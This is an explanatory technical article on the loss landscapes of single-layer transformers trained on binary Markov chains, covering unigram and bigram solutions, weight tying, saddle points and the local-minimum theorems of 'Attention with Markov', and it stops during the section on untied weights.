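# Loss landscapes of single-layer transformers trained on Markov chains

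## The data, the model and the two solutions it can reach

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in the simplest case, the symbols 0 and 1, and outputs a probability for each candidate next token. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. The loss can be pictured as a height above each possible setting of the parameters, and researchers call the resulting surface the loss landscape. Nobody knows its detailed shape for a large language model, but mathematicians can work out much of it by hand for a single-layer transformer and data from a very simple random source.

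The training data come from a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With two symbols, a two-row table describes the chain completely, with one row giving the next-symbol probabilities after a 0 and the other giving them after a 1. A one-layer transformer can reproduce this table exactly, but training often fails to reach that solution. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi et al., 2025) reports that one-layer models frequently learn to predict only how often each symbol occurs overall, regardless of the current symbol, while deeper models reliably learn the right probabilities.

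A group at EPFL in Lausanne and the University of Texas at Austin began this line of work in 2024. The group wrote a workshop version of *Attention with Markov* that year and revised the paper for the ICLR conference in 2025. Before that revision, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Local to Global* by studying how the starting values of the parameters affect where training ends. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) studies a related question for a model that receives only one token of context, namely when training its embeddings from random starting values leads to accurate predictions.

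### The binary chain

Write the sequence as $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$, each entry being 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability that a 1 follows a 0, and $q$ the probability that a 0 follows a 1. Both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The two-row table is then the transition matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1-p & p\\ q & 1-q\end{pmatrix},$$

with the row for a current 0 on top. Since there are only two symbols, it is enough to track the probability of a 1, and a single formula covers both rows:

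$$\Pr(x_{n+1}=1\mid x_n)=p+(1-p-q)\,x_n .$$

Over a long stretch the chain must flip from 0 to 1 about as often as it flips back, because it cannot leave 0 a second time without first returning. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the long-run shares of 0s and 1s, this balance reads $\pi_0\,p=\pi_1\,q$. Together with $\pi_0+\pi_1=1$ it gives the stationary distribution

$$(\pi_0,\pi_1)=\frac{(q,\;p)}{p+q}.$$

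Makkuva and colleagues start the chain in this distribution, so that every position in the sequence has the same symbol frequencies.

They call the sum $p+q$ the switching factor, and much of the later theory depends on whether it is above or below 1. After a 0, a 1 comes with probability $p$, which is larger than the overall share of 1s, $p/(p+q)$, exactly when $p+q>1$. The same comparison holds for 0s after a 1. So a symbol is followed by its opposite more often than the overall frequencies would suggest when $p+q>1$, and repeats more often than they would suggest when $p+q<1$. At $p+q=1$ the two rows of the table are identical, and the sequence amounts to independent tosses of a biased coin. The correlation between neighbouring symbols is $1-p-q$, which is negative when $p+q>1$ and positive when $p+q<1$.

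### Two predictors and what they cost

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over the sequence, where $p$ is the probability the predictor assigned to each symbol before it arrived. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each of two symbols has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats per symbol.

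Suppose a predictor must give the same answer at every position. Its best choice is the true overall frequency $\pi_1$, and its average payment is then the entropy of the stationary distribution:

$$H(\pi)=-\pi_0\ln\pi_0-\pi_1\ln\pi_1 .$$

Language modellers use the word unigram for statistics of single symbols and bigram for statistics of adjacent pairs, so this is the unigram loss. A predictor that knows the table and uses the current symbol pays less. Writing $h(u)=-u\ln u-(1-u)\ln(1-u)$ for the entropy of a coin with bias $u$, its average payment is

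$$H(x_{n+1}\mid x_n)=\pi_0\,h(p)+\pi_1\,h(q)=\frac{q\,h(p)+p\,h(q)}{p+q}.$$

This is the bigram loss, also called the entropy rate of the chain. No predictor can have a lower average loss, because once the current symbol is known, earlier symbols give no further information about the next.

The difference between the two losses is the mutual information of neighbouring symbols, $H(x_{n+1})-H(x_{n+1}\mid x_n)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the next symbol from learning the current one. A unigram predictor misses this reduction because it ignores $x_n$. The mutual information is zero when $p+q=1$ and positive otherwise.

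Two chains on which researchers have trained transformers give a sense of the sizes. In the first, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$. The share of 0s is $0.8/1.3\approx0.615$ and that of 1s about 0.385, so the unigram loss is

$$0.615\times0.486+0.385\times0.956\approx0.666 .$$

To compute the bigram loss, we average the entropy of the next symbol over the two possible current symbols. After a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 0.693. After a 1, its entropy is $h(0.8)\approx0.500$. Weighting these entropies by the shares of 0s and 1s gives $0.615\times0.693+0.385\times0.500\approx0.619$. In the second chain, $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The bigram loss is then $0.6\times0.500+0.4\times0.611\approx0.545$, compared with a unigram loss of 0.673.

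| | $p=0.5,\ q=0.8$ | $p=0.2,\ q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Switching factor $p+q$ | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Shares of 0s and 1s | 0.615 and 0.385 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Correlation of neighbours | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unigram loss (nats) | 0.666 | 0.673 |
| Bigram loss (nats) | 0.619 | 0.545 |
| Gap (mutual information) | 0.047 | 0.128 |

The unigram losses are nearly equal because the symbol frequencies are similar, but the gaps differ by a factor of almost three. For weakly dependent symbols, the mutual information is roughly half the squared correlation, which predicts gaps of 0.045 and 0.125. If a model's loss on the first chain flattens out near 0.666 instead of 0.619, the model has very probably learned only the symbol frequencies.

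### The one-layer transformer

At each position $n$ the transformer receives the symbols $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ and outputs an estimate of the probability that $x_{n+1}=1$. In the equations below, bold letters stand for vectors of length $d$ or for matrices, so the position vector $\mathbf{p}_n$ is unrelated to the flip probability $p$.

**Embedding.** The model turns the current symbol into a vector:

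$$\mathbf{x}_n=x_n\,\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{p}_n .$$

A 1 contributes the learned vector $\mathbf{e}$, a 0 contributes nothing, and $\mathbf{p}_n$ is a learned vector that encodes the position in the sequence.

**Attention.** This layer is the only place where information from earlier symbols can enter:

$$\mathbf{y}_n=\mathbf{x}_n+\mathbf{W}_O\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{att}_{n,i}\,\mathbf{W}_V\,\mathbf{x}_i .$$

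The weights $\mathrm{att}_{n,i}$ are positive and sum to 1 over the positions $i$ up to $n$, so the attention sum is a weighted average over those positions. To compute the weights, the layer takes the inner product of a query vector $\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{x}_n$ with a key vector $\mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{x}_i$ for each position $i$, divides by $\sqrt d$, and applies softmax, which exponentiates and normalises the results. The matrices $\mathbf{W}_V$ and $\mathbf{W}_O$ transform the average before the layer adds it to $\mathbf{x}_n$. Makkuva and colleagues omit $\mathbf{W}_O$ in *Local to Global* and use $\mathbf{W}_V$ alone.

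**Feed-forward.** A small two-step network then acts on each position separately:

$$\mathbf{z}_n=\mathbf{y}_n+\mathbf{W}_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{y}_n),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The intermediate vector is typically four times as long as $\mathbf{y}_n$.

**Linear output and sigmoid.** The model takes the inner product of $\mathbf{z}_n$ with an output vector $\mathbf{a}$, adds a number $b$ (the bias), and squeezes the resulting score, the logit, into the range between 0 and 1:

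$$\mathrm{logit}_n=\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{z}_n\rangle+b,\qquad f_\theta(x_1^n)=\sigma(\mathrm{logit}_n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{logit}_n}} .$$

Here $x_1^n$ is the sequence of symbols up to position $n$, and $\theta$ is the set of all parameters. The model needs only one score because there are two symbols. With a larger vocabulary, it would need one score per token.

The attention and feed-forward layers each add their result to their input through a skip connection. The embedding of the current symbol can therefore reach the output score unchanged, along a direct path. A one-layer model does not need attention for this task. *Focus and Dilution* (2026), a study of how attention develops during training, justifies its one-layer model on similar grounds. Under the Markov assumption, the next token depends only on the current one, so a single attention block suffices. However, that model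 has no feed-forward layer and no skip connection around its attention block, so results about one architecture may not carry over to the other.

The loss that training minimises is the cross-entropy, averaged over the $N$ positions of the sequence:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[x_{n+1}\ln f_\theta(x_1^n)+(1-x_{n+1})\ln(1-f_\theta(x_1^n))\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over all sequences the chain could produce. In the theory, therefore, the model effectively has unlimited data, and a shortage of examples cannot explain a failure. A standard rearrangement splits the loss into a part no model can avoid and a part that measures error:

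$$L(\theta)=H(x_{n+1}\mid x_n)+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true row}\,\big\|\,\text{predicted row}\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the increase in expected log loss, in nats, from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

A *bigram solution* is any setting of $\theta$ at which the output equals the matching row of the table at every position. The divergence is then zero everywhere, and the loss takes its lowest possible value. A *unigram solution* is a setting at which the model outputs $\pi_1$ whatever the input. The easiest way to get one is to set $\mathbf{a}=0$, which reduces the logit to $b$, and then choose $b=\ln(p/q)$, so that $\sigma(b)=p/(p+q)=\pi_1$. For the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, that bias is about −0.47. The constant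 output adds 0.027 nats to the loss after each 0 and 0.079 after each 1. The average of these, weighted by the shares of 0s and 1s, is the gap of 0.047.

### Weight tying

In a full-size language model, one matrix holds a vector for each input token and another holds a vector for computing each output score. Weight tying means using the same matrix for both. In *MiniGPT* (2026), a small character-level language model with a vocabulary of 65 characters and vectors of length 384, tying removes $65\times384=24{,}960$ parameters. Tying can also improve a model's predictions. Press and Wolf popularised it in 2017.

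In the binary transformer, tying sets $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}$ and removes $d$ parameters. That looks like a bookkeeping detail, but it restricts what the direct path can do. Leave out the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward layer for a moment. The logit is then

$$\mathrm{logit}_n=x_n\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{e}\rangle+\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{p}_n\rangle+b,$$

so switching the current symbol from 0 to 1 changes the score by $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{e}\rangle$. To match the table, the score has to be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ after a 0 and $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$ after a 1. The change it needs is therefore

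$$\ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq},$$

which is positive when $p+q<1$ and negative when $p+q>1$. For the chain with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$ it is about 2.23. For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ it is about −1.39.

Without tying, $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{e}\rangle$ can take either sign. With tying it becomes $\langle\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}\rangle=\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$, which cannot be negative, so the direct path can only make a 1 more likely after a 1. When the switching factor exceeds 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, and another part of the network has to reverse the direct path's effect. Makkuva and colleagues recall in *Local to Global* that parameter values that achieve this exist for every $p$ and $q$. The tied model can therefore still represent the chain, but tying may change the loss landscape that training has to cross.

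### Slopes, curvature and critical points

For a function of one variable, the derivative gives the slope. The loss depends on many parameters, and the *gradient* $\nabla L(\theta)$ is simply the list of its slopes, one for each parameter with the others held still. It points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. *Gradient flow* is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move along a smooth curve:

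$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, so it never rises. Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can analyze it with the tools of differential equations. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from random batches of data and often rescales it, so a theorem about gradient flow can guide predictions about a real training run but does not guarantee them.

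The flow comes to rest only where the gradient is zero. These places are the critical points, and they come in several kinds:

- At a *local minimum*, no sufficiently small step lowers the loss. If the loss is nowhere lower, the point is also a *global minimum*. If it is lower somewhere else, researchers speak of a bad local minimum.
- At a *local maximum*, no sufficiently small step raises the loss.
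- At a *saddle point*, some small steps lower the loss and others raise it, as at the top of a mountain pass.

Second derivatives help tell critical points apart. In one variable, a positive second derivative at a critical point means a local minimum and a negative one means a local maximum. In many variables, the second derivatives form a square matrix, the *Hessian* $\mathbf{H}$, and the curvature in a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{H}\mathbf{v}$. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the point is a local minimum. If it is negative in any direction, the point is not. If it is zero in some directions and negative in none, the test is inconclusive. For example, $x^4$ has a minimum at zero and $x^3$ does not, although both have a second derivative of zero there. When the transformer has $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$, changing the attention or feed-forward weights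 alone has no effect on the output, so the loss is constant in many directions and proving that such a point is a local minimum requires more than the Hessian.

A toy loss with two parameters shows how tying them can change the type of a critical point. Let $L(a,e)=ae$ for real numbers $a$ and $e$. Both partial derivatives are zero at the origin. The loss rises along the line $a=e$, where $L=a^2$, and falls along $a=-e$, where $L=-a^2$, so the origin is a saddle. Tying the parameters so that $a=e$ removes the descending direction. The loss is then $a^2$, and the origin is a minimum. Similarly, the unigram solution in the one-layer transformer can be a local minimum when the weights are tied.

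The toy example also shows why training tends to leave saddle points but can take a long time to do so. Under gradient flow, the difference $a-e$ grows in proportion to $\exp(t)$, and the sum $a+e$ shrinks in proportion to $\exp(-t)$. If the difference starts at 0.001, it needs about 6.9 units of time to reach 1. The loss hardly moves for most of that time, which looks like a plateau on a training curve. If the difference starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero and the flow converges to the saddle. Random starting values almost never make the difference exactly zero when the parameters are separate, but tying the parameters forces it to be zero. Makkuva and colleagues follow the usual practice of drawing the starting values from a Gaussian distribution with small variance. Training therefore begins close to the origin, so the shape of the landscape there matters a good deal.

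### One chain or many

Papers on transformers and Markov chains use two different training tasks, often under similar titles. In *fixed-kernel training*, every sequence comes from the same chain, so the transition matrix (the "kernel") and its probabilities $p$ and $q$ stay the same. The model can store the two probabilities in its weights, and the ideal prediction depends only on the current symbol. In *in-context training*, each sequence comes from a new chain with freshly drawn probabilities. No stored values are right for every chain, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

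After the sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, a model trained only on the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ should give a 1 probability 0.5, whatever came before the final 0. A model trained to predict in context should check what followed the earlier 0s, which was a 1 in two cases out of three. If every value of $p$ was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is $(2+1)/(3+2)=0.6$, a formula known as Laplace smoothing. An induction head is a mechanism inside a transformer that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves what came after them.

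"Unigram" also means different things in the two tasks. For a fixed kernel, it is the constant $\pi_1$. In context, it is the share of 1s so far in the given sequence, which the model must compute by attending to earlier tokens. According to the overview of earlier work in *Learning Source Structure* (2026), models trained in context move from uniform predictions to unigram and then bigram ones. Their unigram stage resembles a fixed-kernel model staying at the unigram loss before it improves, but the fixed-kernel model predicts a constant at that stage, while the in-context model computes a frequency from each sequence.

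Whether a one-layer transformer can represent the solution depends on the task. With a fixed kernel, it can represent any binary first-order chain exactly, but training may still fail to find that solution. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reports that in the in-context task, one layer cannot efficiently represent an induction head, whereas two layers suffice for chains of any order. Better training would therefore not help a one-layer model of reasonable size on that task.

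*Transformers on Markov data*, by Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, reports that after long enough training, a transformer of fixed depth with one attention head per layer achieves low loss on chains in which the next symbol depends on the previous $k$. The paper describes this finding as contradicting earlier ones, but its models were trained in context, so their success does not refute reports of failure on a single fixed chain. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, by Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), characterises a loss landscape for a single-layer model on Markovian data. That model uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, and learns in context from chains with randomly drawn probabilities. Because its loss function is different, its minima do not directly show whether a model trained on one fixed chain will settle at the unigram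 solution.

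## Proofs about the full model: when the unigram solution is a local minimum

A tied one-layer transformer can represent every binary first-order chain, yet gradient descent may converge to a different solution. Makkuva and colleagues explain this in *Attention with Markov* with four theorems about the critical points of the loss. The unigram solution is a local minimum when the weights are tied and the switching factor exceeds 1, but the same point is a saddle when the weights are untied. The theorem numbers and proofs below follow the February 2024 version of the paper, since the July 2025 version numbers its theorems differently.

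### The four theorems

The theorems cover the full one-layer model, including attention and the feed-forward layer, for any vector length $d$ and any sequence length $N$. The data come from a binary first-order chain that starts in its stationary distribution. The model has one attention head. Makkuva and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers, because it has little effect in this setting. The loss is the population loss, the exact average over all sequences the chain can produce.

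1. With tied weights, a bigram solution exists for every $p$ and $q$. It is a global minimum, and its loss is the entropy rate.
2. With tied weights and $p+q>1$, there is a unigram solution that is a bad local minimum. Its loss is the unigram loss $H(\pi)$.
3. Without tying, the bigram solution survives. Copying $\mathbf{e}$ into a separate output vector $\mathbf{a}$ turns any global minimum of the tied model into a global minimum of the larger one.
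4. Without tying and with $p+q>1$, the same copying turns the local minimum of Theorem 2 into a saddle point.

The tying condition $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}$ follows from weight tying in a standard transformer, which has one embedding per symbol, $\mathbf{e}_0$ and $\mathbf{e}_1$. With tied weights, the transformer scores each symbol by the inner product of $\mathbf{z}_n$ with that symbol's embedding. The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference of the two scores, $\langle\mathbf{e}_1-\mathbf{e}_0,\mathbf{z}_n\rangle$. Makkuva and colleagues write $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{e}_1-\mathbf{e}_0$ and absorb $\mathbf{e}_0$ into the position vectors, which gives exactly the binary model with a single vector for the two symbols and $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}$. Therefore, $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ is the squared distance between the two embeddings.

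### The gradient at the two solutions

Since the Kullback–Leibler part of the loss is zero at every bigram solution, it is enough to exhibit one to prove Theorem 1. The remaining proofs also need the gradient, which for any parameter $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}L=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Pr(x_{n+1}=1\mid x_n)-f_\theta(x_1^n)\big)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\,\mathrm{logit}_n\Big].$$

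Each term in the gradient is the prediction error times the derivative of the score with respect to the parameter. At a bigram solution all the errors are zero, so the gradient is zero too.

At the unigram solution, the prediction errors cancel on average. In the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the model outputs 0.385 at every position, while the true probability of a 1 is 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The errors, true minus predicted probability, are $+0.115$ and $-0.185$. Weighting them by how often each symbol occurs, 0.615 and 0.385, gives $+0.071$ and $-0.071$. A parameter that shifts the score by the same amount after either symbol therefore has zero gradient.

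When $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$, the model has no parameter that changes the score only after a 1. Such a parameter would have a gradient of 0.071, and gradient descent would lower it. The symbols enter the model through $\mathbf{e}$ and affect the score through $\mathbf{a}$, so their effect contains both vectors as factors, and the derivative of a product is zero when both factors are zero. The whole gradient is zero at this point, and the type of critical point depends on the second-order behaviour of the loss.

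### Constructing a bigram solution

For $p+q\le1$ the direct path is enough. Makkuva and colleagues set $\mathbf{W}_O=0$ and $\mathbf{W}_2=0$, which switches off attention and the feed-forward layer. With all position vectors at zero, the score is $b$ after a 0 and $b+\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ after a 1, so matching the two rows of the transition matrix requires

$$b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \|\mathbf{e}\|^2=\ln\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

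The right-hand side of the second equation is the required score difference, which is nonnegative when $p+q\le1$. For $p=0.2$, $q=0.3$ and $d=4$, one solution has a bias of $-1.39$ and all four entries of $\mathbf{e}$ equal to 0.747. The score is then $-1.39$ after a 0 and $0.85$ after a 1, and the sigmoid converts these to the correct probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7.

| | $p=0.5,\ q=0.8$ | $p=0.2,\ q=0.3$ |
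|---|---|---|
| Score needed after a 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Score needed after a 1 | −1.39 | 0.85 |
| Required score difference | −1.39 | 2.23 |
| Covariance of neighbouring symbols | −0.071 | 0.120 |

For $p+q>1$ the required difference is negative, so the feed-forward layer has to reverse the effect of the direct path. Makkuva and colleagues set $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{1}$, the vector of ones, and every position vector to $-\tfrac12\mathbf{1}$. The input to the feed-forward layer is then $+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}$ after a 1 and $-\tfrac12\mathbf{1}$ after a 0. They set every entry of $\mathbf{W}_1$ to some $w>0$ and let $\mathbf{W}_2=-\mathbf{W}_1^\top$. After a 0, every input to the ReLU is negative, so the layer adds nothing. After a 1, the inputs are positive, and the layer subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ that grows with $w^2$.

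If $r$ is the length of the intermediate vector, the score difference comes to

$$d\Big(1-\frac{w^2rd}{2}\Big).$$

(The paper has $d^2$ in place of $rd$, which is equal when $r=d$.) The expression equals $d$ at $w=0$ and decreases without bound as $w$ grows, so for any negative difference, some $w$ produces it. With $d=4$ and $r=16$, the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ needs $w\approx0.205$ and a bias of 2. The scores are then $-2+2=0$ after a 0 and $-3.39+2=-1.39$ after a 1, which match the table.

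Theorem 3 follows almost immediately. A separate output vector with the same entries as $\mathbf{e}$ produces the same predictions, and correct predictions are sufficient for a global minimum.

### Why tying creates the local minimum

The unigram solution in Theorem 2 has $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$, $\mathbf{W}_O=0$, $\mathbf{W}_2=0$ and $b=\ln(p/q)$. The position vectors, the query, key and value matrices and $\mathbf{W}_1$ can have any values, so the theorem describes a large family of points with the same loss. A short calculation shows why a tied model gets stuck at these points.

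Keep attention and the feed-forward layer switched off, set the position vectors to zero, and let $\mathbf{e}$ grow slightly away from zero. The direct path now adds $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ to the score after every 1 and nothing after a 0. By the gradient formula, the loss changes at first order in $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ by minus the covariance of neighbouring symbols:

$$L\approx H(\pi)-\|\mathbf{e}\|^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_n,x_{n+1}),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_n,x_{n+1})=\pi_0\pi_1(1-p-q).$$

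Raising the score after a 1 lowers the loss if neighbouring symbols tend to agree and increases it if they tend to differ. For the chain with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, the loss falls by $0.12\,\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. For $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, it rises by $0.071\,\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. In the second case, the loss rises whichever way $\mathbf{e}$ points, because reversing $\mathbf{e}$ leaves its squared length unchanged, so gradient descent shrinks $\mathbf{e}$ back to zero.

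The full proof has to allow all parameters to move together. Makkuva and colleagues compute the Hessian and find that it has a single nonzero block, for the bias and the tied vector:

$$\mathbf{H}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{H}_\alpha&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{H}_\alpha=\pi_0\pi_1\begin{pmatrix}1&\mathbf{u}^\top\\ \mathbf{u}&\mathbf{V}\end{pmatrix},$$

$$\mathbf{u}=\frac1N\sum_n\mathbf{p}_n,\qquad \mathbf{V}=\frac1N\sum_n\mathbf{p}_n\mathbf{p}_n^\top+2(p+q-1)\mathbf{I}.$$

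For any small change in $\mathbf{e}$, the bias can shift to whatever value suits it best. The curvature that remains in $\mathbf{e}$ is $\pi_0\pi_1$ times the matrix

$$\mathbf{V}-\mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top=\mathbf{C}+2(p+q-1)\mathbf{I},$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ is the covariance matrix of the position vectors, a measure of how much they vary from one position to the next. A covariance matrix has no negative curvature in any direction. When $p+q>1$ the second term is positive in every direction, so the loss curves upwards however the bias and $\mathbf{e}$ move.

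### Closing a gap in the proof

The large block of zeros in the Hessian leaves the second-derivative test inconclusive, so Makkuva and colleagues argue by contradiction. They incorrectly assume that if the point were not a local minimum, the loss would fall along some straight line leading away from it, which the Hessian rules out. A function can at first rise or stay level along every straight line leading away from a point and still fall below its value there along a curve. One example is $f(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha^2-\alpha\beta^2$. Like the transformer's loss, it curves upwards in $\alpha$, is constant in $\beta$ when $\alpha=0$, and has zeros in the rest of its Hessian. But on the curve $\alpha=\beta^2/2$ it equals $-\beta^4/4$, which is negative arbitrarily close to the origin.

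Theorem 2 is nevertheless correct. The following argument, which is not in the paper, proves it without second derivatives, so it also avoids any difficulty with the ReLU's kink at zero.

As a function of the score, the log loss on a single symbol is convex, so its graph lies on or above each of its tangent lines. Take the tangent at $\ln(p/q)$, the unigram score, and average over all sequences. The result holds for every setting of the parameters:

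$$L(\theta)-H(\pi)\;\ge\;-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_{n+1},\,\mathrm{logit}_n\big).$$

A model can thus beat the unigram loss only if its scores are, on average over positions, positively correlated with the next symbol.

Suppose first that attention is off. The score at position $n$ then depends on the sequence only through $x_n$. Let $\Delta_n$ be the amount by which it is higher after a 1 than after a 0. The inequality becomes

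$$L(\theta)-H(\pi)\;\ge\;\pi_0\pi_1(p+q-1)\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Delta_n .$$

With a switching factor above 1, a model whose average $\Delta_n$ is positive or zero does no better than the constant prediction.

In the tied model, $\Delta_n$ is $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ plus whatever the feed-forward layer contributes. Applying ReLU to two vectors never moves them further apart, which limits this contribution. If $\|\mathbf{W}\|$ denotes the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, then

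$$\Delta_n\;\ge\;\big(1-\|\mathbf{W}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{W}_2\|\big)\,\|\mathbf{e}\|^2 .$$

At the unigram solution $\mathbf{W}_2$ is zero, and close to it the product of the two norms is still well below 1.

Attention changes little in this neighbourhood. Its output depends on the input symbols only through $\mathbf{e}$, and is multiplied by $\mathbf{W}_O$ and then by the output vector, which is also $\mathbf{e}$ because of weight tying. Its effect on the bound is therefore at most a constant times $\|\mathbf{W}_O\|\,\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. For small enough $\mathbf{W}_O$, this effect cannot outweigh the direct path's contribution, so no nearby parameter setting has a lower loss than $H(\pi)$.

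The bound also shows that, with attention off and $p+q>1$, a tied model with $\|\mathbf{W}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{W}_2\|\le1$ cannot beat the unigram loss, whatever the value of $\mathbf{e}$. Small random starting values put a model well inside this region. The skip connection passes the current symbol on at full strength, while the feed-forward layer multiplies it by two small matrices.

### A level path to the bigram solution

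In Theorem 2, the loss is constant across the whole set of unigram solutions with $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{e}=0$ and $b=\ln(p/q)$, so it does not rise in every direction from a local minimum in this set. Parts of the set far from the origin are next to points with lower loss.

We can see this for a chain with $p+q>1$ by keeping $\mathbf{e}$ at zero and changing the other weights. We make every position vector the same positive multiple of $\mathbf{1}$, set every entry of $\mathbf{W}_1$ to $w=\sqrt{2/(rd)}$, and set $\mathbf{W}_2=-\mathbf{W}_1^\top$. Every input to the ReLU is then positive, so the ReLU has no effect, and the feed-forward layer adds $-2\mathbf{y}_n$ to $\mathbf{y}_n$, giving $\mathbf{z}_n=-\mathbf{y}_n$.

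Now let $\mathbf{e}$ grow in the direction of $\mathbf{1}$. The score difference is $-\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$, which has the sign the chain requires. If the bias is optimal at each stage, the loss falls steadily until the model reaches a bigram solution, where $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$ equals the size of the required difference (1.39 for the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$).

The loss never rises along this path. Gradient descent fails to find it because the level stretch has no slope to follow. A small nonzero $\mathbf{e}$ creates a slope for the feed-forward weights, but that slope is proportional to $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2$. With zero position vectors, $\|\mathbf{e}\|$ shrinks under gradient flow at a rate of about 0.142 per unit of time, twice the covariance, so the slope soon fades. Random noise in training could in principle carry the weights along the level stretch, but they would have some distance to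 cover, since $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ start close to zero and each have a norm of $\sqrt2$ in this construction.

### Tied weights with a switching factor below 1

Theorem 2 gives a condition that is sufficient for a local minimum, and Makkuva and colleagues note in its proof that for $p+q<1$ the same point could be either a local minimum or a saddle. Their Hessian contains the answer. The curvature in $\mathbf{e}$ is proportional to $\mathbf{C}-2(1-p-q)\mathbf{I}$, so everything depends on how much the position vectors vary:

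- If their variance in some direction is below $2(1-p-q)$, the loss falls when $\mathbf{e}$ grows in that direction, and the point is a saddle.
- If their variance exceeds $2(1-p-q)$ in every direction, the point is a local minimum even though neighbouring symbols tend to agree.

The second case arises because the tied vector $\mathbf{e}$ is also multiplied with the position vectors. As $\mathbf{e}$ grows, it improves the score after each 1, but it also adds $\langle\mathbf{e},\mathbf{p}_n\rangle$, which makes the score vary with position even though position doesn't help predict the next symbol. If the position vectors differ enough, this variation raises the loss more than the improvement lowers it.

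For the chain with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.3$, the threshold is a variance of 1. Gaussian starting values with a small variance fall far below it, so the unigram solution is a saddle for a tied model that starts close to the origin when $p+q$ is well below 1. As $p+q$ approaches 1 from below, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and even modest differences between position vectors can produce a local minimum. The gap between the unigram and bigram losses also shrinks. At $p+q=0.98$, the threshold is 0.04, the correlation of neighbouring symbols is 0.02, and the gap is about 0.0002 nats.

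In the abstract of the published ICLR version, Makkuva and colleagues say they precisely characterize when the local optima occur. For the tied model, though, the 2024 theorem alone settles only one side of $p+q=1$, and on the other side the answer depends on the position vectors.

### Separate weights and the escape from the saddle

Without tying, the direct path contributes $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{e}\rangle$ to the score difference, which is negative when the two vectors point in opposite directions. Setting $\mathbf{a}=-\mathbf{e}$ with $\|\mathbf{e}\|^2=1.39$, for example, gives the chain with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ exactly the difference it needs, with no help from the feed-forward layer. Near the origin, with zero position vectors, the loss is

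$$L\approx H(\pi)+\kappa\,\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{e}\rangle,\qquad \kappa=\pi_0\pi_1(p+q-1).$$

This is the earlier toy loss $ae$ with vectors in place of numbers and a coefficient in front.

For general position vectors, the nonzero block of the Hessian now covers the bias, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\mathbf{H}_\alpha=\pi_0\pi_1\begin{pmatrix}1&\mathbf{u}^\top&0\\ \mathbf{u}&\frac1N\sum_n\mathbf{p}_n\mathbf{p}_n^\top&(p+q-1)\mathbf{I}\\ 0&(p+q-1)\mathbf{I}&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

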